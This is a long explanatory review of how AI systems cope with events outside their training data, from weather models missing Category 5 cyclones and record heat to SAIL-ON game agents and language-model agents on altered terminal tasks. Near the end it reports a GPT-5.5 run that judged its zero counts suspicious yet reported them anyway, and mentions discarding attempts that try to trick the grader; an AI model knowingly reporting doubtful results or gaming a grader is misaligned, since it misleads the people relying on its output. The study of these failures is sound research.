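Ordinary tests would not have exposed the problem. The networks trained without strong cyclones matched the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. Disagreement among the forecasts for Lee would not have given a warning either, since all 255 were wrong in the same direction.

The networks' training data already contained many low-pressure readings, because the pressure in storms outside the tropics often falls below 988 hectopascals. But those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and they can have low pressure with light winds. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat released by condensing water, and their winds strengthen steadily as the pressure falls. A detector that checked only whether a pressure reading lay within the global range would therefore have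 missed what was unfamiliar about a Category 5 cyclone.

Training on cyclones in other oceans did help. Networks trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many storms there, and for 3 of the 13 they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. The North Atlantic results were similar. Sun and colleagues add in *SIAM News* that AI models can also forecast extreme rain that is new to one region but common elsewhere. They base this partly on the 2024 Dubai floods.

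Engineers often propose adding physical laws to the training. In a real cyclone, above the layer of air near the ground, the pull towards the low-pressure center roughly balances the forces from the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*.

Here *Z* is the height of a surface of equal pressure, *r* the distance from the center, *V* the wind speed, *g* the strength of gravity and *f* the effect of the Earth's rotation. Within about 200 kilometers of the center, FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance. But the networks trained on all the data broke it about as badly as those trained without strong cyclones, and still predicted Category 5 storms. Enforcing the balance might therefore make the forecasts more realistic without making the networks better at extrapolating.

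Sun and colleagues tested one early model on one kind of weather. They chose an early model partly because newer ones cost more to train. They expect other AI models to fail similarly because those models learn in much the same way, but call this speculation.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Another approach is to test finished AI models on real record-breaking weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The comparison used thousands of record hot, cold and windy events, according to *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026). HRES did better than the AI models, which predicted too few records and made them too mild,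 especially for heat.

Single events are a poor guide to how well AI models forecast extremes. In a presentation of the study, Zhang and colleagues noted that AI models forecast the 2021 North American winter storm well but did worse than HRES on that year's Pacific Northwest heatwave. In the radio piece *AI and weather forecasts*, Simon (2026) claims that the conventional US model predicted the February 2026 blizzard in the north-eastern United States days ahead, while AI models were less certain. He cites no forecasts or scores, so the claim is unconfirmed. He also says the blizzard was Manhattan's ninth-biggest snowstorm, which puts it within the historical record.

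Zhang and colleagues tested only deterministic AI models, which give one answer per forecast. Researchers usually train these to minimize squared error, which can keep them from predicting records. Suppose the local record is 38°C, and tomorrow's high has an 80 percent chance of being 34°C and a 20 percent chance of being 41°C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 35.4°C. Over many such days, its mean squared error is half that of a forecast that picks 34°C or 41°C at random with those odds. But the random pick predicts a record on a fifth of the days, and the average never does.

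HRES is more like the random pick, because it calculates one possible course of the weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing it with an average confuses the type of forecast with its quality. Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell also favors forecasts that tend to be too warm. In the example, a program that always predicted 41°C would get a perfect score on those days, even though it would be useless on all the others.

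They instead compared forecast probabilities of record heat over all the world's land in 2022. Two AI systems, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, produce 56 and 64 possible outcomes per forecast, and the European Centre's physical ensemble produces 50. The forecast probability *p* of a new record is the share of outcomes above the old one. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the record fell and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The table also includes a version of the physical ensemble that Wessel and colleagues corrected with a simple statistical formula fitted to earlier years.

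| System | Brier score for records, three days ahead | Records hotter than every outcome in the forecast | Records observed for each one expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ensemble | baseline | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physical ensemble, corrected | 14% better | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% better | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% better | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The physical ensemble's outcomes were too similar and too cool. In London on July 19, 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 outcomes, even in the forecast made twelve hours before. The correction removed most of these misses but resulted in too many predicted records. The AI systems predicted close to the right number.

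These results depend somewhat on which weather data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's operational estimate of each day's weather, which contains 795,818 records for the year. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When they scored the forecasts against ERA5, the AI systems lost much of their lead, and the physical ensemble had better Brier scores for records at midnight Greenwich time. The AI systems again came out ahead when scored against readings from 5,778 weather stations, although half of the station records still exceeded every outcome they forecast. The study covers one year and one variable, and the European Centre has since improved its ensemble's resolution.

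This result doesn't contradict the cyclone experiment. A record in the study is a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for that place, month and hour. A temperature that breaks London's July record is common in Baghdad, so the training data contained many hotter days, and the networks may have applied what they learned from one region to another. The networks trained without strong cyclones had no comparable tropical storm from any region in their training data. Wessel and colleagues accept that AI models may still be unable to extrapolate beyond their training data, but their results show that Zhang and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence of this. The comparison is still a good reason not to base warnings on a single averaged forecast. According to Physics World, the Geneva and Karlsruhe team is now evaluating probabilistic models too.

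### Simulating rare storms for training

Giving rare storms more weight in training doesn't help if the training data contains none. A physical model can simulate them, but this takes a great deal of computation. If an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each simulation, 400 simulations will produce it 0.4 times on average.

Amaury Lancelin, Alexander Wikner and colleagues reduced the computation needed with a method they published in *Physical Review Letters* in August 2026. They start many simulations in a physical climate model, and a fast AI model estimates which ones are heading towards a heatwave. The method drops the unpromising simulations, continues from the promising ones, and repeats this several times. For heatwaves in France and the American Midwest, 400 guided simulations gave nearly the same results as 50,000 ordinary ones, according to the University of Chicago.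 The comparison doesn't test whether the physical model is right about real heatwaves, and that model left out climate change.

Researchers can then add the simulated extremes to an AI model's training data. *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events* (Hassanzadeh, 2026) reports that retraining a network on just a few simulated cases can be enough for it to forecast gray swans accurately. A press release on GlobeNewswire (2026) puts the number as low as five, but it gives no details of the experiment, and the figure doesn't appear in the *SIAM News* article it announces. Such a small number is plausible if the network already has most of what it needs, as the transfer between oceans suggests. But the physical model must simulate the extreme correctly, and someone must first decide which kind of extreme to simulate. When KataGo's developer trained the program on examples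 of a known weakness, new versions of the attack still worked.

Some researchers use AI models to estimate the odds of extremes directly. Berkeley Lab's *using machine learning based weather model emulators to quantify weather extremes* describes how Paciorek and Cooley fitted extreme-value statistics to the output of such a model to estimate rainfall heavy enough to occur only once in 100,000 years. Sun and colleagues warn that long runs of simulated weather may contain no reliable information about events stronger than those in a short training record. If they are right, simulating more years reduces the random error in such an estimate but not the error from the model itself.

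### Generating disasters absent from the training data

*Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data* (Chu, August 2026) reports on a program that generates plausible disasters without having trained on any. The method comes from *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning* (Chang and Sapsis, 2025), which begins by proving that a program that fits ordinary data well will, under certain conditions, get the distribution of outcomes wrong if the data contain no extremes. Small datasets often contain none. If extremes make up 1 case in 1,000, a sample of 51 cases has a 95 percent chance of including none.

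Their remedy is to tell the program how common extremes should be. In their main test, the input *x* is a coarse map of a day's rainfall over the United States, the output *u* is a detailed map, and *g* is the highest rainfall anywhere on the detailed map. They train a network φ to reduce

(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(φ(*xᵢ*), *uᵢ*) + λ · *W*₁(*g*(φ(*x*)), ν₀).

The sum measures the error on the *n* days for which detailed maps are available. The reference distribution ν₀ describes how often the daily maximum should reach each level, and *W*₁ measures how far the network's maxima depart from it. *W*₁ is the average difference between network and reference values of equal rank. If the network's maxima are 10, 20 and 30 millimeters and the reference values are 10, 20 and 90, *W*₁ is 60/3, or 20. The constant λ sets the weight of the *W*₁ term.

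The network trained on six months of detailed maps and then produced maps for 25 years. An ordinary network trained on the same maps almost entirely missed the heaviest rainfall, while the new one matched its frequency closely. But Chang and Sapsis had calculated ν₀ from the full 25 years, so the network received the frequency and size of extremes that were absent from its training maps.

Matching the distribution doesn't determine where or when an extreme occurs. The network sometimes put heavy rain in the wrong place or on a day that had none. On the days with the heaviest rain, its error across the map was 9 to 10 percent higher than the ordinary network's. In a simpler test, Chang and Sapsis trained 20 networks to find a hidden peak on a plane, and the networks put it in widely different places. Chang and Sapsis call the results candidate extremes. These could help a planner test a sea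 wall against many possible storms, but they don't predict which storm is coming.

For events more extreme than any on record, someone has to assume the shape of the tail, the part of ν₀ that covers the largest values. Suppose two experts agree that a city gets 100 millimeters of rain in a day once in 10 years and 200 millimeters once in 100 years. One expert assumes that every extra 100 millimeters makes a storm ten times rarer, so 400 millimeters falls once in 10,000 years. The other assumes that every doubling makes it ten times rarer, so 400 millimeters falls once in 1,000 years. A 25-year record is too short to show which is right, and the network would reproduce whichever tail it was given.

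Chang and Sapsis confirmed this by deliberately supplying too heavy a tail, which made the generated rainfall heavier too. They note that the experiment doesn't validate the larger amounts, and leave certifying ν₀ to future work. Physics or statistical theory sometimes suggests a reasonable tail. When neither does, the method shows what an assumed disaster could look like but not how likely it is.

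### Black swans in an unchanging world

A dangerous event can also surprise people in an unchanged environment if they misjudge its probability or the loss it would cause. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park et al., 2024) proposes this misjudgment as a neglected source of black swans. It defines such an event as a situation and an action that together have a small but real probability, which the observer treats as zero, and lead to a loss that the observer greatly underestimates.

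For example, suppose a trade earns $1 on most days but loses $2,000 on one day in 1,000. On average, it loses about $1 a day. A trader who treats the loss as impossible expects to gain $1 a day. If he corrects the probability but believes the loss would be only $500, he still expects to gain about 50 cents a day. He has to correct both errors to see that he should stop.

Lee and colleagues borrow their description of these errors from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people distort values and odds. They prove that the distortions don't change the best choice in some very simple problems, but can change it in problems with as few as three states and two steps. They also prove that, with more experience, the observer's estimates converge to the world as the observer perceives it. Under certain conditions, this perceived world still differs from the real one no matter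 how much experience the observer has.

Lee and colleagues' main example is the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. They argue that only investors' perception changed in the final 72 hours, since the US government's measure of the bank's ability to absorb losses stayed at 11.7 percent. This is not a convincing case of an unchanging environment, because a bank depends on lenders' confidence and its situation changes when they lose it. The classification is also very broad, since they prove that any black swan counts as one in an unchanging environment if the time interval is short enough.

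The paper contains theory about human perception and no experiments with learning programs. The cyclone experiment is a partial parallel, because the physics never changed and the networks trained without strong cyclones never produced a realistic Category 5 storm. But their error came from missing examples, which simulated storms might supply. In Lee and colleagues' model, the observer may already have encountered the dangerous event and recorded it as harmless, and more examples recorded the same way would not correct the mistake.

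## Agents tested on games whose rules were secretly changed

Researchers can change the rules of a game to test an agent, whereas they can't change the physics of the atmosphere to test a forecasting program. SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), the DARPA programme that Senator announced, tested agents this way from 2019 to 2023. DARPA's web page *SAIL-ON* contrasts the rigid rules of board games with what troops face, such as an enemy's surprise actions, changing weather and unfamiliar terrain.

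*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme, in which ten teams designed agents and six evaluated them. The agents played Monopoly, Angry Birds, a Minecraft task, a game based on the shooter Doom, and CartPole, in which a player keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Other tests, like those of the smart-home system OTACON, involved recognising activities or images. By the end, each agent had to handle every type of novelty on the programme's list in three of these domains and a military one.

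### Why the designers could not see the changes

Before SAIL-ON, the people who designed an agent often also chose the changes used to test it. A designer who knows that gravity will change can, perhaps without meaning to, build an agent that watches for changes in gravity. Its success would then reflect the designer's advance knowledge more than the agent's ability to adapt. Holder and colleagues say that such experiments misrepresent what agents can do and often lead to over-engineered applications that fail in the real world.

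SAIL-ON therefore had separate evaluators invent the changes, and designers had to submit their agents without knowing what the changes would be. Kejriwal and Thomas, who built the programme's Monopoly simulator, call such experiments "double-blind" in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025). An agent also had to start reacting as soon as the change appeared and could not go offline to retrain.

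Their simulator can make hundreds of changes, and some that look alike have very different effects. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, make up the blue group. If Boardwalk turns lime green, it forms its own group, and its owner can build on it immediately. If both turn lime green, nothing important changes. A detector that reacted to unfamiliar colours would flag both games alike.

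### Eight types of novelty

AI researcher Pat Langley proposed an early way to classify such changes in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019). He distinguishes changes to space and time, to the things in the world, to the processes that act on them, and to the constraints they obey. He suggested that agents would recover more easily from new kinds of things than from new processes. SAIL-ON's researchers revised their own list several times and ended with eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess.

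| Type | What is new | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board has more columns |
| Agents | Other players | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | Other players' behaviour | The opponent takes more time per move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| Interactions | How things affect each other | Capturing a piece also removes one of your own |
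| Environment | Conditions that apply to everything | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | What players are trying to achieve | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
| Events | Sequences of changes that no player directly causes | Captured pieces return after a delay |

Two of the listed examples, a new opening and a slower opponent, leave the rules of chess intact, and a program that searches well needs no new rules to deal with them. Such changes can still be harmful, since the ring attack on KataGo also came from an opponent playing in a new way. The other six examples all change something a search program has to know, such as the starting position, the result of a move or the test for winning.

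### Two ways to score recovery

In a SAIL-ON trial, an agent begins a series of games under the normal rules. At some point the rules change without warning and stay changed until the end. A second program, the baseline, plays the same series. It is strong at the normal game but cannot adapt.

The first score, novelty reaction performance, compares the adaptive agent after the change with the baseline before it:

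NRP = *P*(agent, after) / *P*(baseline, before).

*P* is whatever measures success in the game, for instance the share of games won. An NRP of 1 means that the agent does as well under the new rules as the baseline did under the old ones. The second score, performance task improvement, compares the two programs after the change:

PTI = *P*(agent, after) / (*P*(agent, after) + *P*(baseline, after)).

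A PTI of 0.5 means they do equally well. The evaluators also calculated PTI for the first and last tenths of the games after the change, to separate a quick recovery from a slow one. The invented win rates below show why one score is not enough.

| Rule change | Baseline before | Baseline after | Agent after | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupts the old strategy | 60% | 20% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
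| Hardly matters | 60% | 58% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Makes winning nearly impossible | 60% | 2% | 6% | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The best NRP comes from the change that required no adaptation, and the best PTI comes from a change after which the agent still loses 94 percent of its games. Neither score uses the agent's own record from before the change. An agent that won 80 percent of its games before the change and 60 percent afterwards would have an NRP of 1 against this baseline, despite winning a quarter fewer games.

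Papers also define NRP differently. In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues divide the agent's later score by the sum of that score and the baseline's earlier one. Their formula would give the agent in the first row an NRP of 45/105, or 0.43, and equal performance would give 0.5.

SAIL-ON did not grade detection by ordinary accuracy because a program can score 50 percent without detecting anything. A program that declares every game novel is right about all the games after the change and wrong about all those before it, so its accuracy averaged over the two periods is 50 percent. A program that never raises an alarm gets the same score. The count of correct detections that SAIL-ON used for OTACON gives both programs zero.

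### Predicting, noticing, repairing and planning again

In Langley's definition of the task, an agent has expertise that works in familiar conditions and a little experience of a changed environment where that expertise works badly. The agent must find out when the change happened and how to revise its expertise to perform acceptably again. His example is an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that strays near a volcanic vent, where it meets upward currents and chemicals that damage its batteries. Reinforcement learning typically needs millions of attempts, so it may not help a vehicle that might not survive a second.

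He argues that the vehicle must be able to pursue its goals with the knowledge it has, compare what happens with what it expected, work out which part of its knowledge is wrong, and correct that part. Relearning everything would waste time, because most of what it knows about the sea is still true.

HYDRA, a system that Shiwali Mohan and colleagues built for SAIL-ON, follows this plan closely. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, wrote its model of each game in a formal language that describes actions, events and continuous processes separately. In Angry Birds, where the player launches birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs sheltering among blocks, one process describes a bird's flight and one event describes its collision with a block. HYDRA reads the positions of objects from the game. It fills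 in what it can't observe with assumptions, such as a value of 9.8 for gravity and 10 health points for a certain pig. It then works in a cycle:

1. It selects a task, such as hitting the farthest pig, and uses the model to plan a shot that should succeed.
2. It takes the shot and records what happened. Monitors check for unfamiliar objects, for changes in the game that the model did not predict, and for falling performance.
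3. If the mismatch suggests that the game has changed, it searches through possible changes to the model for one that makes it competent again. A heuristic, or rule of thumb, guides the search.
4. It plans the next shot with the repaired model.

As an invented example, suppose the model gives birds a launch speed *v* of 20 meters per second and sets gravity *g* at 9.8. Over level ground, a bird launched at 45 degrees should land *v*²/*g* = 400/9.8, or about 41 meters away, but it lands 82 meters away. Halving gravity to 4.9 or raising the launch speed to 28.3 would explain this. So would countless combinations of smaller changes to both, so it makes sense for the search to try changing one number at a time first.

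Both repairs also predict the same curved path, because its shape at a given angle depends only on *v*²/*g*, but the flight takes 5.8 seconds with weak gravity and 4.1 with a fast launch. If HYDRA picked the wrong repair, it would still aim the next bird correctly. The mistake would matter only if a plan depended on something other than the bird's path, such as how hard a falling block will hit a pig.

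This kind of repair is possible because gravity is a single number in the model, whereas MuZero would have to relearn gravity from many games. Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapted to certain types of novelty after little play, and that people can read the changes it made to its model. They also found that policies learned by reinforcement learning could become ineffective after a change.

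HYDRA can also respond to a change without identifying it. In the Minecraft task, it gathers and trades materials to make a pogo stick. If its usual methods fail, it explores other rooms, then opens safes and chests, and finally tries to mine objects it doesn't recognise.

Several assumptions made the task easier. Each trial had at most one novelty, which appeared between games and then lasted, so HYDRA never faced a change in the middle of a game, which was Senator's original case. The novelties in its three test games could not change the agent's goal or give it a new kind of action.

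Mohan and colleagues defend the limit of one change by comparison with machines, where two parts rarely fail at once if they fail independently. The limit also shortens the search. If a model has 20 numbers and each could take 10 new values, there are 200 possible single changes but 19,000 possible pairs of changes. Outside games, though, changes are often not independent, as when a pandemic alters travel, shopping and work in the same month.

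### Coltrane and the unfamiliar dice

*Coltrane* (Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2025), from the company Charles River Analytics, aims to recognise a harmful change immediately and characterise it from the few observations available. According to Holder and colleagues, the system searches for small edits to a program describing the game and judges them by probability, a method called probabilistic program synthesis.

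In a simplified Monopoly example, the agent's model has players rolling two six-sided dice, and then someone rolls a total of 14. This is impossible under the old model, so something must have changed. One small edit to the model adds a third die, which gives a total of 14 with probability 15/216, or 6.9 percent. Another gives the two dice eight sides each, which makes the probability 3/64, or 4.7 percent. If both edits seemed equally likely beforehand, the third die is now only about 1.5 times as likely as the eight-sided dice. A later total of 2 would rule out the third die, because three dice can't add up to less than 3.

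Coltrane must then work out how to play with the new dice. If two properties of the same colour lie two squares apart, a player who lands on the first has a 1 in 36 chance of hitting the second on the next roll with two dice, and no chance with three. Kejriwal and Thomas point out that extra dice therefore reduce the income from a colour group, while owning all four railroads remains lucrative. An agent that modelled the new dice but kept the old property values would be like the counter player who had the new goal and the old table. To avoid this, Coltrane uses Monte Carlo tree search to find new weights for the features that guide its planning.

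### Monopoly results from 2021

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues entered a much simpler agent in SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests, and it beat the other teams on most measures. As Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) explain in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, it looks only one move ahead, because dice, cards and three opponents create too many possible futures to search. It values a position by adding up:

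- the value of the properties it owns and has not mortgaged;
- the rent it expects to gain or lose over the next few turns;
- the rent it expects to gain or lose over several trips around the board;
- the most promising colour group it could complete and build on.

The agent halves a group's potential rent for each property it still lacks. With one property out of three, it counts a quarter of the rent. If a rule change reduces the group to two properties, it counts half, using the same formula and without retraining. The agent also updates the rents, prices and dice probabilities in the formula as it plays. It avoids moves that could leave it unable to pay the highest rent it might owe in the next round, which helps whatever has changed.

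Each trial consisted of 100 games against three copies of the evaluators' baseline player. In one game, the evaluators introduced a novelty that remained for the rest of the trial. They sorted novelties into three types, using an earlier version of the programme's list: new classes of objects or actions, changes to attributes such as rents or mortgage rates, and changes to representations such as the order of properties on the board. They also labelled each novelty easy, medium or hard. The "best rival" columns give the best result by any other team.

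| Novelty | Correctly detected | Best rival, detected | Games won | Best rival, games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% | 64% |
| Class, easy | 40% | 20% | 71% | 58% |
| Class, medium | 47% | 20% | 65% | 62% |
| Class, hard | 48% | 24% | 29% | 43% |
| Attribute, easy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 62% |
| Attribute, medium | 90% | 90% | 94% | 69% |
| Attribute, hard | 75% | 20% | 62% | 46% |
| Representation, easy | 52% | 3% | 75% | 58% |
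| Representation, medium | 32% | 13% | 78% | 51% |
| Representation, hard | 32% | 20% | 82% | 68% |

The agent won more games under the hard representation changes than under the normal rules. Its opponents had to play by the new rules too, so it may have won more because they played worse, not because it exploited the changes. Under hard class changes, its win rate fell to 29 percent, barely above the 25 percent that four equally good players would each average, while the best rival won 43 percent. The rival figures may come from different teams in different rows, so we can't tell from them how far any one rival fell.

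The agent's detection rate was only weakly related to its win rate. It detected 32 percent of the hard representation changes and won 82 percent of the games with them, while it detected 48 percent of the hard class changes and won 29 percent of those games. Across all nine kinds of change, the rank correlation between the two rates is about −0.2. Nine points are too few to prove much, and some changes were surely harder to play under than others. But a likely explanation is that the agent gets many current facts about the board directly from the simulator and puts them into its formula whether or not it has classified them as new.

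### What the programme's organisers concluded

The organisers, Holder and colleagues, likewise report that across the programme as a whole, how well an agent recovered did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the novelty. Some agents did well without adapting because their methods did not depend on whatever had changed. Detection also takes time and computation that an agent could use for playing, so designers have to balance the two.

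More surprisingly, characterising the novelty did not significantly help agents adapt to it. In the last phase, agents had to describe each change using the programme's list of types, in a language agreed with the evaluators. Such a label would help little, because knowing that a chess novelty is an "interaction" doesn't tell a player that they now lose a piece whenever they capture one. HYDRA and Coltrane do more than label a change when they repair their models, but the gravity example suggests that even a wrong repair can be good enough for the next shot.

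Holder and colleagues give no figures for either lesson, and they were involved in the work themselves. Senator ran the programme, and Bryan Loyall led the paper on Coltrane. The Monopoly table supports the first lesson, but only for one game. The only evidence for the second is their summary.

They also found no clear way to measure beforehand how difficult a novelty would be, partly because the difficulty depends on the agent. In the Monopoly test, for example, the agent did best on the representation changes labeled "hard" and worst on those labeled "easy." The secrecy that made the tests fair also makes it difficult for peer reviewers to verify the results. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did not know which hard class changes their agent had failed on, so they could not diagnose the failure.

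### Angry Birds with people as well as programs

None of these scores measures how well a person would do. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compared people with 11 programs on altered versions of Angry Birds. It applied eight novelties, one for each type on SAIL-ON's list, to five kinds of physical problem, such as hitting a pig with a rolling or falling object. In one version, gravity pulls upwards. In another, round wooden blocks repel each other and attract everything else. Each of the 40 combinations had 350 generated levels.

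They designed the altered levels so that each required a different solution from the normal version, and every solution involved the changed object or force. A program therefore couldn't score well just because the change was irrelevant, as could happen in Monopoly.

Gamage and colleagues measured the share of altered levels that a player passed overall, which is higher for players that learn faster, and the share passed towards the end, which reflects only the final level of skill. Suppose one player fails the first two of 40 altered levels, another fails the first 20, and both pass the rest. Their overall scores are 0.95 and 0.5, although both pass all of the last ten.

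People performed far better than the programs. Some programs that played the normal levels well did significantly worse after a change, and those able to adapt typically took longer to do so than people did. The seven learning programs had the advantage of being told by the researchers when the change appeared. They had also trained on normal levels of the same design as those in the test.

The comparison between adults and programs shows fairly who copes better, but it is less fair as a test of who learns faster from scratch. Adults have seen magnets, fans and storms, and can imagine a world turned upside down, while all of these were new to the programs. The programs were rule-based players and reinforcement learners from 2023 or earlier. A language model would bring some of the same background knowledge as a person.

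### Whether a planned surprise can be a black swan

One objection to this whole line of research is that the designers planned every surprise. They knew that a change would come, that it would last, and roughly which types were possible. Lehman and colleagues' complaint about training on variants applies to testing as well, because adding more variants still covers only the possibilities someone has listed. The tests also don't involve extreme events, since the worst outcome is losing at Monopoly.

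The organisers answer this partly by pointing to the firewall. A novelty must be unforeseen by the agent and its designers, though an evaluator can know about it. This fits Taleb's view that a black swan depends on the observer. But Holder and colleagues also concede the main point when they write that "true open-world tasks are those we have not yet considered". Nobody can put such a task in a test without first considering it.

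With this concession, the tests reveal little about foresight, but they still measure how well an agent recovers from a change whose details its designers did not know. Engineers need agents that can do this even when a change falls within a familiar category.

The designers' expectations also shape the repairs, which is a harder problem. Mohan and colleagues advise designers to include as many relevant aspects of the environment in the model as feasible, so that the agent can later modify them. HYDRA can detect a change in gravity because someone made gravity a number in its model. If the model's language couldn't express a change, such an agent would have only general responses, like exploring another room.

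The Monopoly agent's worst result fits this explanation. Its formula could account for new rents, prices and dice, but probably not for an unfamiliar class of object or action. Another team's agent won 43 percent of its games under the same category of change, so the difficulty can be overcome, at least by an agent built differently.

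## Language-model agents facing hidden or altered rules

HYDRA could repair only the parts of a game that its designers had written into its model. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is not limited to a predefined set of parts. It has learned from a vast amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, so a person can describe a new rule to it in ordinary words, and it can also write down and revise its own guesses. In 2026, several groups tested how well agents built on language models cope when researchers hide or change the rules.

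### How a model adapts without retraining

Given some text, a language model computes

*P*(next word | context, θ),

the probability of each word that could come next. θ stands for the numbers set in training, which stay fixed while people use the model. The context is all the text the model has to work with, including its instructions, its earlier actions and their results. An agent works in a loop. The model writes an action, other software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next action. An unexpected result can therefore change what the agent does next even though θ stays the same.

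In the game with six counters, a program that had learned the table for the old goal would keep taking two counters until someone retrained it. A language model told in its context that taking the last counter now loses can work out the new table in writing and take one. But if most descriptions of such games in its training data say that taking the last counter wins, θ makes the old move more likely, and the reasoning in the context has to outweigh that.

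The model retains what it learns in this way only while that information is in its context, which has a maximum length. The software around the model, called a harness, supplies its tools, runs the loop and controls what stays in the context. When the context fills up, one harness may drop the oldest text while another has the model summarise it. Two agents with the same model can therefore differ a great deal in how well they adapt.

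### Rules that someone states

Applying an unfamiliar rule is easier to test than discovering one. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 and other language models familiar tasks with one stated change, such as adding in base 9 instead of base 10, or judging chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares. In base 9, the answer to 5 + 6 is 12, meaning one nine and two ones, but a model that relied on remembered sums would give 11. The models generally did better than chance on the altered tasks but clearly worse than on the normal ones, so part of their skill depended on the usual conditions.

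Those models are now several generations old. A September 2026 study tested much newer ones, presenting the same altered tasks both with the change stated and with it hidden.

### Breaking one assumption behind a successful run

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal to process files, install software or run servers. A successful run usually relies on things that the instructions never mention, such as a folder that accepts new files. Their system, AGNI, breaks one of these assumptions and leaves the instructions and the test for success unchanged. It uses OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 at every stage:

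1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 lists what the attempts relied on. The assumptions may concern what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it may do, or how the computer responds.
3. GPT-5.5 proposes a change that would break an assumption, builds the altered environment, and writes a solution that works there.
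4. AGNI checks that the new solution succeeds and that the original reference solution now fails.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times. AGNI keeps it only if at least one attempt succeeds, every successful attempt adapts to the change, and none tries to trick the grader.

In one task, the agent has to start a server that keeps running in the background. Agents normally do this with the nohup command, but the altered environment contains a fake nohup that fails to launch the server. One run of GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, read the log, identified the obstacle and started the server without nohup. Another run kept retrying nohup and never started the server.

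Other changes produce no error message. In one task, an agent had to count log-file lines containing words such as "ERROR". AGNI stored the same text in a different encoding, which put extra zero bytes between the letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 noted that its zero counts looked suspicious but reported them anyway. In another, GPT-5.4-mini inspected the bytes, decoded the files and got the right counts.

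Singh and colleagues compare an agent's success rate on the original tasks (*P*base), on the altered tasks (*P*novel), and on altered tasks whose instructions disclose the change (*P*disc). They calculate three measures from these rates:

- adaptation gap = *P*base − *P*novel
- disclosure gain = *P*disc − *P*novel
- recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

If an agent's success rate fell from 90 to 60 percent, but was 81 percent with the rules disclosed, the gap would be 30 points and the gain 21, so disclosure would recover 70 percent of the loss.

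Seven models, all using the same harness, attempted 140 pairs of tasks from the Endless Terminals collection, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Each model attempted every task five times. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Altered | TB-Lite, original | Altered | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
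| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 93.2 | 71.7 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 83.6 | 58.3 | 73.8 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 70.2 | 49.3 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 52.7 | 17.6 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 48.3 | 16.6 | 40.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 32.4 | 10.3 | 21.1 | 6.9 |
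| Average | 84.1 | 53.4 | 63.6 | 37.6 | 56.2 | 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks in all three collections. Success rates fell by an average of 30.7, 26.0 and 16.5 percentage points. The drop on Terminal-Bench 2, the third collection, is small partly because the models already failed many of the original tasks. As a share of the original success rate, the average losses were 37, 41 and 29 percent. Mistral-Large-3 lost only 14.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2, but that was about two thirds of its original success rate.

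Models that did better on the original tasks did not always adapt better. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change but more than 12 points lower than either afterwards.

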